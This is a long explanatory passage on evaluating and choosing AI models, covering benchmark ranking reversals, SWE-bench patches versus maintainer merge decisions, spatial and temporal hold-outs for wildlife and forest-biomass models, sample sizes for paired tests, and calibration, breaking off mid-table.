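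The same two models ranked in the opposite order on a different set of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a similar pattern for the previous pair of models in Epoch's own index, where GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software benchmarks. As with the satellite rankings, a broad average can hide a reversal in the field a user cares about.

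The Remote Labor Index sets a stricter standard than a list of requirements by measuring the share of freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, on which human evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. In a later update, the scores were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also ran in better agent software, so the models account for only part of the rise. These rates are far too low for unsupervised use, but the choice of model still mattered a great deal, since Fable 5 completed 2.5 times as many projects acceptably as GPT-5.5.

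### Passing the tests and getting merged

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check it. In the actual projects, volunteers called maintainers decide whether to merge a patch (accept it into the program). They also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

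METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches by five models. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one. Because reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these.

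METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, while the maintainers would have merged about 21%. Dividing 21% by 0.68 to adjust for how strictly the maintainers judged human work gives about 31%. METR itself calculates an adjusted gap of 24 percentage points between the two rates.

That figure is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The 95% interval for the human merge rate runs from about 55% to 81%, which by itself would put the gap anywhere from about 18 to 30 points. The maintainers' standards therefore affect the size of the gap but can't explain all of it.

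METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. OpenAI warns that such tests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change and they may fail other good solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, but correcting for the observed rate barely changed METR's result.

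METR had made a similar comparison in 2025, using 18 tasks and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but METR's staff judged none of its patches ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, and a longer patch gives reviewers more to find fault with.

Both comparisons show a large drop in score. The 2026 study contains only suggestive evidence that the order of models would also change. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality, so a maintainer might well prefer Opus 4. Opus 4 passed on nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. But across the four Claude models, a higher test score generally went with more mergeable code, and METR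 says explicitly that it isn't telling people to stop comparing models by benchmark.

Each model in the 2026 study also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap was measured on models that are now more than a year old.

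Cognition, which makes coding agents, has since built a benchmark called FrontierCode that grades patches by whether a maintainer would merge them. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that senior open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria for the first version, published in June 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. Version 2.0 followed in October and uses the same standard. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in Anthropic's own comparison. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. For someone who wants mergeable code, FrontierCode's metric is closer to what they need than a test suite is, provided its criteria match what their own project's maintainers would ask for.

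### A competition with hidden tasks

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. All teams had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition ranked the instructions and software that each team added to the model. Teams in the planning track improved how the agent divides a job into steps, and teams in the execution track improved how it carries out a fixed plan.

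Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios with other kinds of equipment. Of the 149 teams that registered, only 24 got a public score above zero, and 11 completed both tracks.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
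| Average change | −11.3 | −1.4 |
| Spearman's rho, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Planning scores fell by 11 points, but the ranking stayed largely the same. Execution scores hardly fell, yet the public ranking did not help predict the hidden one. An organiser who checked only the average score would have worried about the planning track, although the execution track had the less reliable public ranking.

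The execution result is weak evidence, however. With 13 teams, the 95% interval for rho runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The scores are also coarse, because each of the 11 scenarios is worth about 9 points. The public leader in execution fell from 72.7 to 45.5, or from 8 scenarios to 5. Two other teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6, or from 5 scenarios to 7.

Changes of this size can happen by luck alone. An agent that succeeds half the time will have a score with a standard error of about 15 points on 11 scenarios. Suppose that the teams' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and are exactly the same on both sets. The expected correlation between public and hidden scores is then only

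10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31,

and with 13 teams a result of −0.13 would not be very surprising. Since all the teams used the same model and the same plans, their true abilities may have been close together. Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores carry no signal about hidden performance in execution, but 11 scenarios may simply have been too few to find one.

The final ranking also depended on how the organisers combined the scores. One component was supposed to count for 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it counted for almost nothing. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking with 80 combinations of this component's scale and the track weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. The average Kendall's tau with the official ranking was 0.61, so on average the order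 reversed for about one pair of teams in five.

### Ranking systems by how well their order carries over

Some of the same researchers propose a remedy. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, want leaderboards to use predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between the systems' order on the benchmark and their order on new tasks. They suggest measuring it in three ways:

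- Hold out a random part of the benchmark. This is the mildest test, so passing it means little.
- Hold out a whole category. A leaderboard might rank agents on chillers and four other categories, then check the order on hydraulic pumps.
- Rewrite the tasks without changing what they ask. For example, "Chiller 6" gets a new name, or the request includes irrelevant details.

They also sketch a score for each system,

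PV = α × (mean score) − β × (variation in rank) − γ × (spread of scores across tasks).

The variation in rank is the standard deviation of the system's rank across the three kinds of test. The weights α, β and γ would come from fitting the score to results on held-out tasks, which nobody has yet done.

This score is harder to justify than the correlation. A low correlation is a good reason not to choose a system from a benchmark's leaderboard, but it doesn't show which system to choose instead. The score is meant to show this by penalising systems that change rank, but it penalises a system that climbs from tenth to second as much as one that falls from second to tenth. A user with results on new tasks could just rank the systems by those results.

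The proposal does come with conditions for its own refutation. Its authors say they will publish it as refuted if a controlled experiment fails to show the following:

1. The rank correlation between the benchmark and new tasks is below 0.85 in at least two of the three kinds of test.
2. Systems in the benchmark's top three fall out of the top five on new tasks in at least 10% of trials.
3. Systems with higher mean scores also vary more on new tasks, with a correlation above 0.2.
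4. The top ten by the new score and the top ten by mean score overlap by less than 0.85, measured as the number of systems on both lists divided by the number on either.

Stating thresholds in advance is good practice, but some of these are easy to meet. If one system in the top ten changes, the two lists share 9 of 11 distinct systems, an overlap of 0.82, which satisfies the fourth condition. Under the first condition, a benchmark that orders five pairs in six correctly would still count against leaderboards, because a rho of 0.85 corresponds to about 17% of pairs reversed if the scores are roughly normal. Short tests would also lower the correlation through noise alone, as they may have done in the competition.

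At one point, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats a fall in scores as a change in ranking. It cites Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test as the classic demonstration that rankings change under a modest shift in the data, but in that test the accuracies fell and the rankings mostly held. It also cites an industrial study in which the agents' pass rate was 84% on tasks about bearings but 43% on tasks about motors, and fell from 81% to 49% when the requests were as vague as an operator's might be. These figures raise serious doubts about the agents' reliability, but they don't show that a different agent would have done better.

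The authors acknowledge that they haven't tested predictive validity at scale and that all their evidence comes from industrial maintenance. They also have no data connecting any ranking with results in real plants, such as how often operators override an agent.

### When a person uses the model

Benchmarks usually give the model a complete question, but a member of the public has to decide what to tell it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and how urgently to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

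When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Some participants left out important symptoms when they described the case. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant didn't include it in the final answer.

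Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. A clinic that chose one of the three models for its exam score would have had little reason to expect its patients to make better decisions with it than with a search engine.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the figures shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026. The study's design is still useful because it measures the decisions people make with a model's help. The study also shows that how people use a model, which a leaderboard can't measure, can matter more than the differences between models.

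### Evidence that rankings agree

Other evidence suggests that models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. A single index of capabilities makes sense only if scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In Lee's figures for GPT-6 Astra, the mathematics and software scores are both within four points of the overall score. In Epoch's October round, the open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks. They also trail the best closed models on benchmarks, so using an index to rule them out for this work would have been a good decision.

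Agent benchmarks agree less closely. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites another team's finding that rank correlations between six of them range from 0.32 to 0.85. If these are Spearman coefficients, about 17% to 39% of pairs of systems change order from one benchmark to another. Each ranking therefore gives some information about the others, but not much where the correlation is near 0.32.

Some of the disagreement may come from unequal preparation. One developer may have trained its model on many questions in a benchmark's format, while another hasn't. To remove this advantage, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. The rankings on different benchmarks became much more alike, and a single number per model could reproduce most of the pattern of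 scores. Unequal preparation is a different problem from test answers leaking into the training data, or from developers submitting only the best of many private versions.

Rankings made this way should help a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, because it wants to know which candidate will be best after training. But someone who uses a model as released gets only the preparation the developer gave it, so the disagreement between ordinary rankings still matters to them, even if more training would remove it.

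### What a finished task costs

Models with equal scores can differ greatly in cost. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison from September, notes that the two models tied at 53 on an independent index and had the same price per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. But the same task cost twice as much with one model as with the other. The tie also depended on the version of the index, as an outdated one had Anthropic's model ahead by 66 to 61.

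A price per token isn't a price per task because agents use different numbers of tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At these prices, an agent that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs

0.5 × $8 + 0.05 × $40 = $6.

An agent with the same prices that needs twice as many tokens costs $12.

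The time spent checking the work can matter more than either figure. Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each result, and rejected results are worthless. Including review, each attempt then costs $26 with the cheaper agent and $32 with the more expensive one. If the reviewer accepts 50% of the cheaper agent's results and 60% of the other's, each accepted result costs $52 with the cheaper agent and $53 with the more expensive one. If checking takes 40 minutes, those costs rise to $92 and $87, so the more expensive agent costs less per accepted result.

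The advantage disappears if both agents produce equally acceptable work. Mowshowitz thinks that Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends it for long or difficult tasks. Kan and colleagues likewise say that its price isn't justified for many tasks. Users can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Le Recul found that the maximum setting, the one that everyone tests, was the worst value in both companies' ranges. A user who plans to run a model at a lower setting should compare scores and costs at that setting.

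## Testing the candidates on new places and later dates

After using the requirements and published results to narrow the list to a few models, the user can compare them on labelled data from the job itself. The outcome depends heavily on how the user picks the test data.

### Why a random split flatters a model

Many camera traps take pictures in bursts. If a fox stands in front of a camera for ten frames, a random 90/10 split will typically put nine in the training set and one in the test set. The model can get the test frame right because it closely matches the other nine. Even if the split keeps bursts together, the model can learn that pictures with a certain fallen log usually show foxes, which helps only at the camera facing that log.

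Satellite pixels present the same problem. A four-hectare wheat field covers 400 pixels at 10 metres, all with much the same soil, sowing date and weather. A random split puts some of these pixels in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can score well by recognising the field.

The remedy is to split the data by a larger unit, such as the camera, the region or the year, and to put all of a unit's data in either training or test. *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (Norman, Bischoff and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of split on pictures from forests in Malaysian Borneo. The mean F1 was 0.76 when bursts were kept together but the same cameras appeared in training and test, and 0.32 when whole cameras were held out. The two tests used slightly different sets of species, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

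Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, helped a lot. With cropped pictures and training data from every type of habitat, F1 was 0.87 on familiar cameras and 0.77 on new ones. But the cropping program missed some animals, and counting those as errors lowered accuracy by 5 points.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a similar result from Canada, where the best of six networks had 95.6% accuracy at the training locations and 68.7% at new ones.

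*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets with hold-outs of this kind. Its camera-trap dataset, iWildCam, has 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing, according to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021). A standard model had a macro-F1 of 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from the test cameras. For satellite images of buildings and land use, the training data end before 2013 and the test data start in 2016. Accuracy in the world region where the model scored lowest fell from 48.6% to 32.3%. These drops aren't typical of all datasets, because *WILDS* includes only datasets with large drops.

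A model's score can also drop because the test data is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some countries, which makes the heads difficult to pick out even for a model trained there. To separate this effect from that of unfamiliar data, *WILDS* compares two models on the same test pictures, one trained partly on data from the test region and one trained without it. On wheat, the first scored 63.3% and the second 49.6%, so most of the 14-point gap is due to unfamiliar data rather than difficult pictures.

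Three training methods meant to make models more robust to new places scored 32.8, 23.9 and 15.1 on iWildCam's new cameras, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training. A claim of robustness is therefore worth checking on held-out cameras.

Testing on held-out cameras from the same projects may still be too easy. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested DeepFaune-SSA, a model for African wildlife whose developers had split their data by site. Its macro-F1 was 0.995 on the developers' validation sites. Its accuracy was 0.901 on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none from its training sources. Macro-F1 and accuracy are different measures, so the gap only roughly indicates how much performance dropped.

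Fergus ran three other models on the same pictures, and the choice of model mattered far more than the drop in accuracy. SpeciesNet, a global model, had an accuracy of 0.530, and two detectors trained on regional data had 0.556 and 0.547. The ranking of these three depends on the job, though. SpeciesNet usually found the animal but often gave only a broader label, such as the genus, while the two detectors found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures. A ranger who wants an alert for any large animal would probably prefer SpeciesNet to either detector.

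### A dispute over forest maps

Holding out larger areas makes a test harder, and can make it too hard. Ecologists have argued about this since 2020, mainly over maps of forest biomass (the weight of living trees per hectare).

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) averaged measurements of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries within each of about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest to predict each square's biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data. They tested it in two ways, by holding out random tenths of the squares and by holding out each of 44 geographic clusters in turn.

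| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographic clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | – | 82.0 |

R² is the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions account for. The model seems to explain more than half of that variation under the random test, but under the spatial test it hardly beats a program that predicts the same value for every square.

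Ploton and colleagues tested how well the model predicted biomass farther from its training data by removing all training squares within a set distance of each test square. R² was about 0.50 with no gap, 0.15 with a gap of 50 kilometres, and almost zero beyond 100. A random forest given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The satellite and climate data apparently helped mainly by indicating each square's location to within about 25 kilometres, which was useful because nearby squares have similar biomass.

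Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) that this kind of test does not measure a map's accuracy, which is its average error over all its pixels. Many of those pixels lie near a training point, and accurate predictions there should count. A test that removes every nearby training point measures error only where prediction is hardest.

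They supported this with a simulation in the Amazon, where they treated an existing biomass map as the truth so that they could calculate the real error everywhere. They drew 500 training points, trained a random forest, estimated its error by several methods and compared each estimate with the real error. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the points. Spatial hold-outs overestimated the error in all three. Random hold-outs were nearly right when the training points were spread over the whole area, but underestimated the error when the points were clustered.

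Only a separate probability sample, in which every pixel has a known, nonzero chance of selection, estimated the map's error correctly on average in every case. The simplest version picks test pixels at random from the whole map. Their distances from the training points tend to match those of the map's pixels as a whole, so their average error is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error. The estimate is unbiased even if neighbouring pixels are alike, because the test pixels are chosen at random.

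The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The African measurements came in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found that random hold-outs overestimate accuracy when data are clustered. The model's real accuracy across central Africa probably lies between the two test results. Roberts et al. (2017), who recommended splitting data into blocks, had already warned that blocks can overstate the error by forcing a model to predict for conditions absent from its training data.

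In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon simulation and added two cases, one with moderately clustered training points and one where the map covers a wholly new region. They recommend choosing hold-outs so that the distances from test points to training points match those from the map's pixels to training points. This comes close to a random split when the training points cover the map evenly, and leaves larger gaps between test and training points when they are clustered. The method gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region, where even spatial hold-outs were too optimistic. For such regions, they advise using the map only where conditions resemble those in the training data. Linnenbrink helped develop the matching method, so other groups should test it on other maps.

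A probability sample is still the best option, but it requires sending people to random points, some deep in a forest. Existing field data often can't replace it. According to *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data*, national forest inventories in Europe follow different protocols and mostly restrict access to their plots.

### Which test answers which question

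None of these biomass studies compared rival models, so they show how far off a score can be but not whether the error would change which model ranks first. An invented example shows how the choice of test could change the ranking. Model A is right 95% of the time near the training data and 70% of the time far from it, while model B is right 92% and 80% of the time. A random split puts A ahead by 3 points, and a spatial hold-out puts B ahead by 10.

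Let *p* be the share of the map that lies near training data. Model A is better overall when

95*p* + 70(1 − *p*) > 92*p* + 80(1 − *p*), so 3*p* > 10(1 − *p*), so *p* > 10/13 ≈ 77%.

If 90% of the map is near training data, A scores higher than B, 92.5% to 90.8%. If only half is, B scores higher, 86% to 82.5%. The user can't choose between them from either split without also knowing *p*.

The test should therefore copy the way the user will apply the model.

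| Question | Test data |
|---|---|
| How will it do on more pictures from the same cameras and months? | A random sample of whole bursts |
| How will it do at new cameras in the same area? | Whole cameras left out of training |
| How will it do in another region? | Whole regions left out, preferably several |
| How will it do at the same cameras next season? | All pictures after a cut-off date |
| How will it do at new cameras next season? | Later pictures from cameras left out of training |
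| How accurate is this finished map on average? | A probability sample of the mapped area |
| The same, when no such sample exists | Hold-outs with distances matched to the map |

A single held-out region or year can be unusual, as in the WorldCereal tests, where the held-out year seemed easier than the others. It is safer to hold out several and report the results separately. The user also needs separate data for tuning. *WILDS* tunes its camera-trap models on pictures from 32 cameras that appear in neither the training data nor the test.

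The user should also check where a downloaded model's training data came from. Many public wildlife models were trained on the same few public archives, so a "new" public test set may include images from cameras that also supplied a candidate's training data.

### The same cameras, months later

*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a model for British mammals and warns that the model's strong scores don't show how well it will perform at a new site, with a new camera or in a new season. Many reserves leave their cameras in place for years, so for them the season often matters most. Snow, new growth and migration change the background and the mix of animals.

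Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, built a benchmark called StreamTrap to study this. It covers 546 cameras from 17 datasets, and each camera has more than 1,000 pictures taken over at least six months. They divided each camera's pictures into 30-day intervals and merged any interval of fewer than 200 pictures with a neighbour. A model can train on all labelled pictures up to the end of one interval and is then tested on pictures from the next.

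They began with BioCLIP 2, the model that did well on fungi and plants in BioBench, without training it on pictures from any of the cameras. Its balanced accuracy, which is recall averaged over species, was above 90% on 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% on another 162. The average of 84.3% is therefore little help to a reserve with a dozen cameras, some of which might need no further work while others need a great deal. The model's average confidence predicted its accuracy only moderately well, so a reserve can't safely use confidence in place of labelled pictures.

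When a model scores poorly on a camera, an obvious response is to retrain it on that camera's past pictures. Jeon and colleagues tried this on 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of starting scores.

| Version of BioCLIP 2 | Mean accuracy on 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on past pictures | 53.2% |
| Better recipe, past pictures | 82.2% |
| Better recipe, pictures from all intervals | 90.4% |

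Ordinary retraining made the model worse on future pictures at all 20 cameras, and accuracy at one fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. Two species typically make up about 71% of a camera's pictures, so the retrained model learns to favour them. The training pictures include few examples of other species, and the common species may change by the next interval.

The better recipe combines two changes. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which protects what the model has already learned. Balanced softmax, a modified training objective, corrects for how common each species is in the training pictures. In a separate experiment with training pictures from all intervals, neither change helped noticeably by itself, so a team that tried them one at a time would probably have dropped both. Together they raised accuracy from 85.9% to 90.3%.

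Even the better recipe did worse than no retraining at 5 of the 20 cameras. Those 5 had all started at 73% or higher. A reserve whose model already works well should compare the retrained version with the original on later pictures before switching.

The last row of the table uses labels from the future, so it isn't a realistic option. Its result suggests that changes over time account for part of the remaining gap. But those changes don't explain all the harm from ordinary retraining, because even with pictures from every interval, it did worse than no retraining at 214 of the 546 cameras.

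Jeon and colleagues also tested two rules for deciding when to retrain, one based on the model's confidence and the other on how unusual the new pictures looked. Following either rule led to the better option 47% or 48% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Further fixes raised average accuracy on 50 other cameras from 79.8% to 86.7%, but only with settings chosen by looking at the test results, which users would not have in advance.

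StreamTrap is closer to real use than a random split, but it still leaves out some of the hardest parts of that use. The tests contain equal numbers of pictures of each species, so the scores don't measure what share of a season's pictures the model would get right. They include only pictures in which a detector was more than 80% confident of an animal, which excludes many animals that are blurred or half-hidden. The main tests also give the model the species to expect at each camera, and they don't count species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval.

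These choices affect which version ranks first. Jeon and colleagues picked ten cameras at random and put the rare species back in the data. In a separate test on those cameras, they made the model choose among all 1,096 labels in StreamTrap.

| Version of BioCLIP 2 | Main test | With rare species | With all 1,096 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% | 73.1% | 37.8% |
| Better recipe, past pictures | 83.7% | 73.4% | 76.7% |
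| Better recipe, all intervals | 88.3% | 66.8% | 86.1% |

The version that leads the main test by almost 5 points comes last when rare species are included. Ten cameras are too few to show how often this happens, but a reserve that watches for rare animals shouldn't choose a model by a test that excludes them. The last column also shows that an untrained model scored about 45 points lower without a good local species list.

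### When the next case is a new disaster

A reserve can at least label some pictures from its own cameras before choosing. Emergency services choosing software to grade building damage in satellite images can't do this, because the disaster they need it for hasn't happened yet. The next disaster may strike a region with different housing, and clouds may force the services to use a different kind of satellite.

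Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, conclude that nobody can guarantee a model's performance on new data from its competition score. They head that part of their review "The impossibility of predicting performance on a new dataset", but the evidence they give there supports only the weaker claim that such prediction is difficult. They cite two papers, neither about damaged buildings. One discusses the fragility of benchmarks in general, and the other tried to predict rankings of computer-vision methods in new settings and found this "far from being an easy or solved problem".

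Their advice is still sensible. They suggest comparing each model with a simple baseline instead of relying on its absolute score, and accepting that different places may need different models. A service could use maps of earthquake faults to find high-risk areas and choose a model in advance for the typical housing there.

The closest available test is to hold out whole past disasters. Image tiles from one hurricane share the same storm, building styles and satellite pass, so splitting them at random has the same fault as splitting a burst. But holding out whole disasters leaves few independent cases. Suppose one of two models does better in 8 of 10 held-out disasters. If the models were equally good, one or the other would still do better in at least 8 about 11% of the time.

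For buyers, Cioppa and colleagues recommend "golden samples", test cases that an independent body holds and never releases, even after the evaluation. These stop developers from tuning a model to the test. But each score the body reports reveals a little about the answers, so the samples become less secret over repeated evaluations. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks. Golden samples also have to resemble the next disaster, which secrecy does not ensure.

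### How many pictures a local test needs

Suppose a reserve is comparing two candidates whose true accuracies on its pictures are 90% and 87%. Its staff want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), with the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when the models are equally accurate. These choices correspond to the normal distribution values 0.84 and 1.96.

If each model labels a different random sample, the number of pictures per model is

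n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770,

or about 3,540 labelled pictures in all.

It is much cheaper to run both models on the same pictures. Give each picture a value of +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy, *d*. If exactly one model is right on a share *q* of the pictures, the variance of the values is *q* − *d*², so

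n = 7.85 × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*².

With *q* = 10% and *d* = 3 points, this gives 7.85 × 0.0991 / 0.0009, or about 860 pictures, shared by both models. Both models tend to get the same difficult pictures wrong, and the paired test cancels out that shared difficulty. If *q* were only 5%, 430 pictures would be enough. If the models' errors were unrelated, *q* would be about 20% and the test would need a single set of 1,770 pictures.

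The user can compare the two models with McNemar's test, which uses only the pictures that exactly one model gets right. In a typical test of 860 pictures, the better model would be the only one right on 56 and the other on 30. The difference between these counts divided by the square root of their sum is 26/√86 ≈ 2.8, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

A reserve that has to pick one of the models anyway can test them on fewer pictures. If both models are tested on the same 200 pictures, the better one would score higher about nine times out of ten. If the models are so close that testing on 860 pictures doesn't show which is better, the reserve might as well take the cheaper one.

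Rare species require larger random samples. If the two percentages are the models' recall for lynx, and *q* is again 10%, the test needs 860 pictures of lynx. If lynx appear in 2% of pictures, a random sample would have to contain 43,000 pictures to include that many.

### Why correlated pictures raise the number

The formulas assume that each picture adds independent information. Two frames from one burst, or a hundred pictures from one badly lit camera, add less. If a test uses *m* pictures from each camera, and the +1, 0 and −1 values from the same camera have a correlation of *r*, the required number grows by a factor of

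1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With 20 pictures per camera and *r* = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the test needs about 2,500 pictures from 125 cameras. With 5 pictures per camera, the factor is 1.4, and about 1,200 pictures from 240 cameras are enough. Adding pictures from the same cameras helps less and less. Even with unlimited pictures from each camera, the test would need at least 0.1 × 860 = 86 cameras.

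Fergus's results show the size of this effect. Fergus resampled whole camera sites to calculate the published 95% interval for the best model's accuracy, which runs from 0.894 to 0.908. If the 31,131 pictures were independent, the interval would be less than half as wide. For estimating that model's accuracy, the pictures are about as informative as 7,000 independent ones.

The penalty applies when the reserve wants to know how the models will do at other cameras or in other seasons. If it only wants to label its existing archive, it can draw single pictures at random from the whole archive and use the original formula. Wadoux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to maps.

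### Choosing which pictures to label

Running the models on unlabelled pictures costs little compared with paying an expert to check them, so the reserve can use the models' answers to decide which pictures to label. If two models give the same answer for a picture, they are both right or both wrong, so the picture can't affect the difference in their accuracy. To compare two models, an expert only needs to label the pictures on which the models disagree.

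Suppose the models in the example disagree on 12% of a large archive. On 6.5% only the better model is right, on 3.5% only the other is, and on 2% they give different wrong answers. Among the disagreements, the better model leads by 3/12, or 25 points, and exactly one model is right 83% of the time. The formula then gives

n = 7.85 × (0.833 − 0.25²) / 0.25² ≈ 97.

About 100 labels, drawn at random from the cases where the two models disagree, can replace 860 when comparing them. But this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models make. If both call every lynx a cat, they never disagree about a lynx, and the better model may still be unfit for the job.

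The reserve can also estimate accuracy by labeling some pictures from each group and weighting the results by group size. Suppose the models disagree on a tenth of the pictures in an archive, and the reserve labels 100 disagreements and 100 agreements. If one model is right on 60 of the disagreements and 95 of the agreements, its plain average is 77.5%, but its estimated accuracy on the archive is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%. The same approach works for rare species. The reserve can label most of the pictures that any model calls a lynx and a small random share of the rest, since only the random share can include lynx that every model missed.

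With more than two candidates, the reserve can label pictures in batches and drop models that fall clearly behind, so that later labels help separate the leaders. It should require a wider lead than usual before dropping a model, because checking for a significant difference after every batch makes it more likely that one will appear by chance. Pictures chosen for training are also a poor test set, even for a model that wasn't trained on them, because people usually choose difficult or unusual pictures, which don't represent the archive.

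The winner's score will usually be a little too high. If five models with unrelated errors are all 88% accurate and the reserve tests them on 200 pictures, the highest score will average almost 91%. A reserve that needs at least 90% could accept a model that falls short. It can avoid this by setting aside some labelled pictures and using them once, to score the model it has chosen.

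## Checking whether a model's confidence can be trusted

Even the model that did best in a local test can have misleading confidence scores. Wildlife projects use these scores to decide which pictures an expert reviews, which ones nobody looks at again and, often, which labels enter a statistical model.

Downey's *Don't discard that pangolin* describes an ecologist whose cameras record about 100 videos of other species and 100 blank ones for every video of a pangolin. A model can often remove 80% of the unwanted videos while losing 10–20% of the wanted ones. In a season with 10 pangolin videos and 2,000 others, the ecologist would have only 400 unwanted videos to watch but would lose one or two of the pangolin videos. To choose a sensible cut-off for discarding videos, the ecologist needs to know what the model's scores mean.

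### Two equally accurate models

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 pictures that it labels with 80% confidence, about 80 should have the correct label. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

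ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin *b*, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence.

Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 pictures.

| Confidence | A: pictures | A: mean confidence | A: right | B: pictures | B: mean confidence | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 200 | 52% | 50% | 100 | 55% | 50% |
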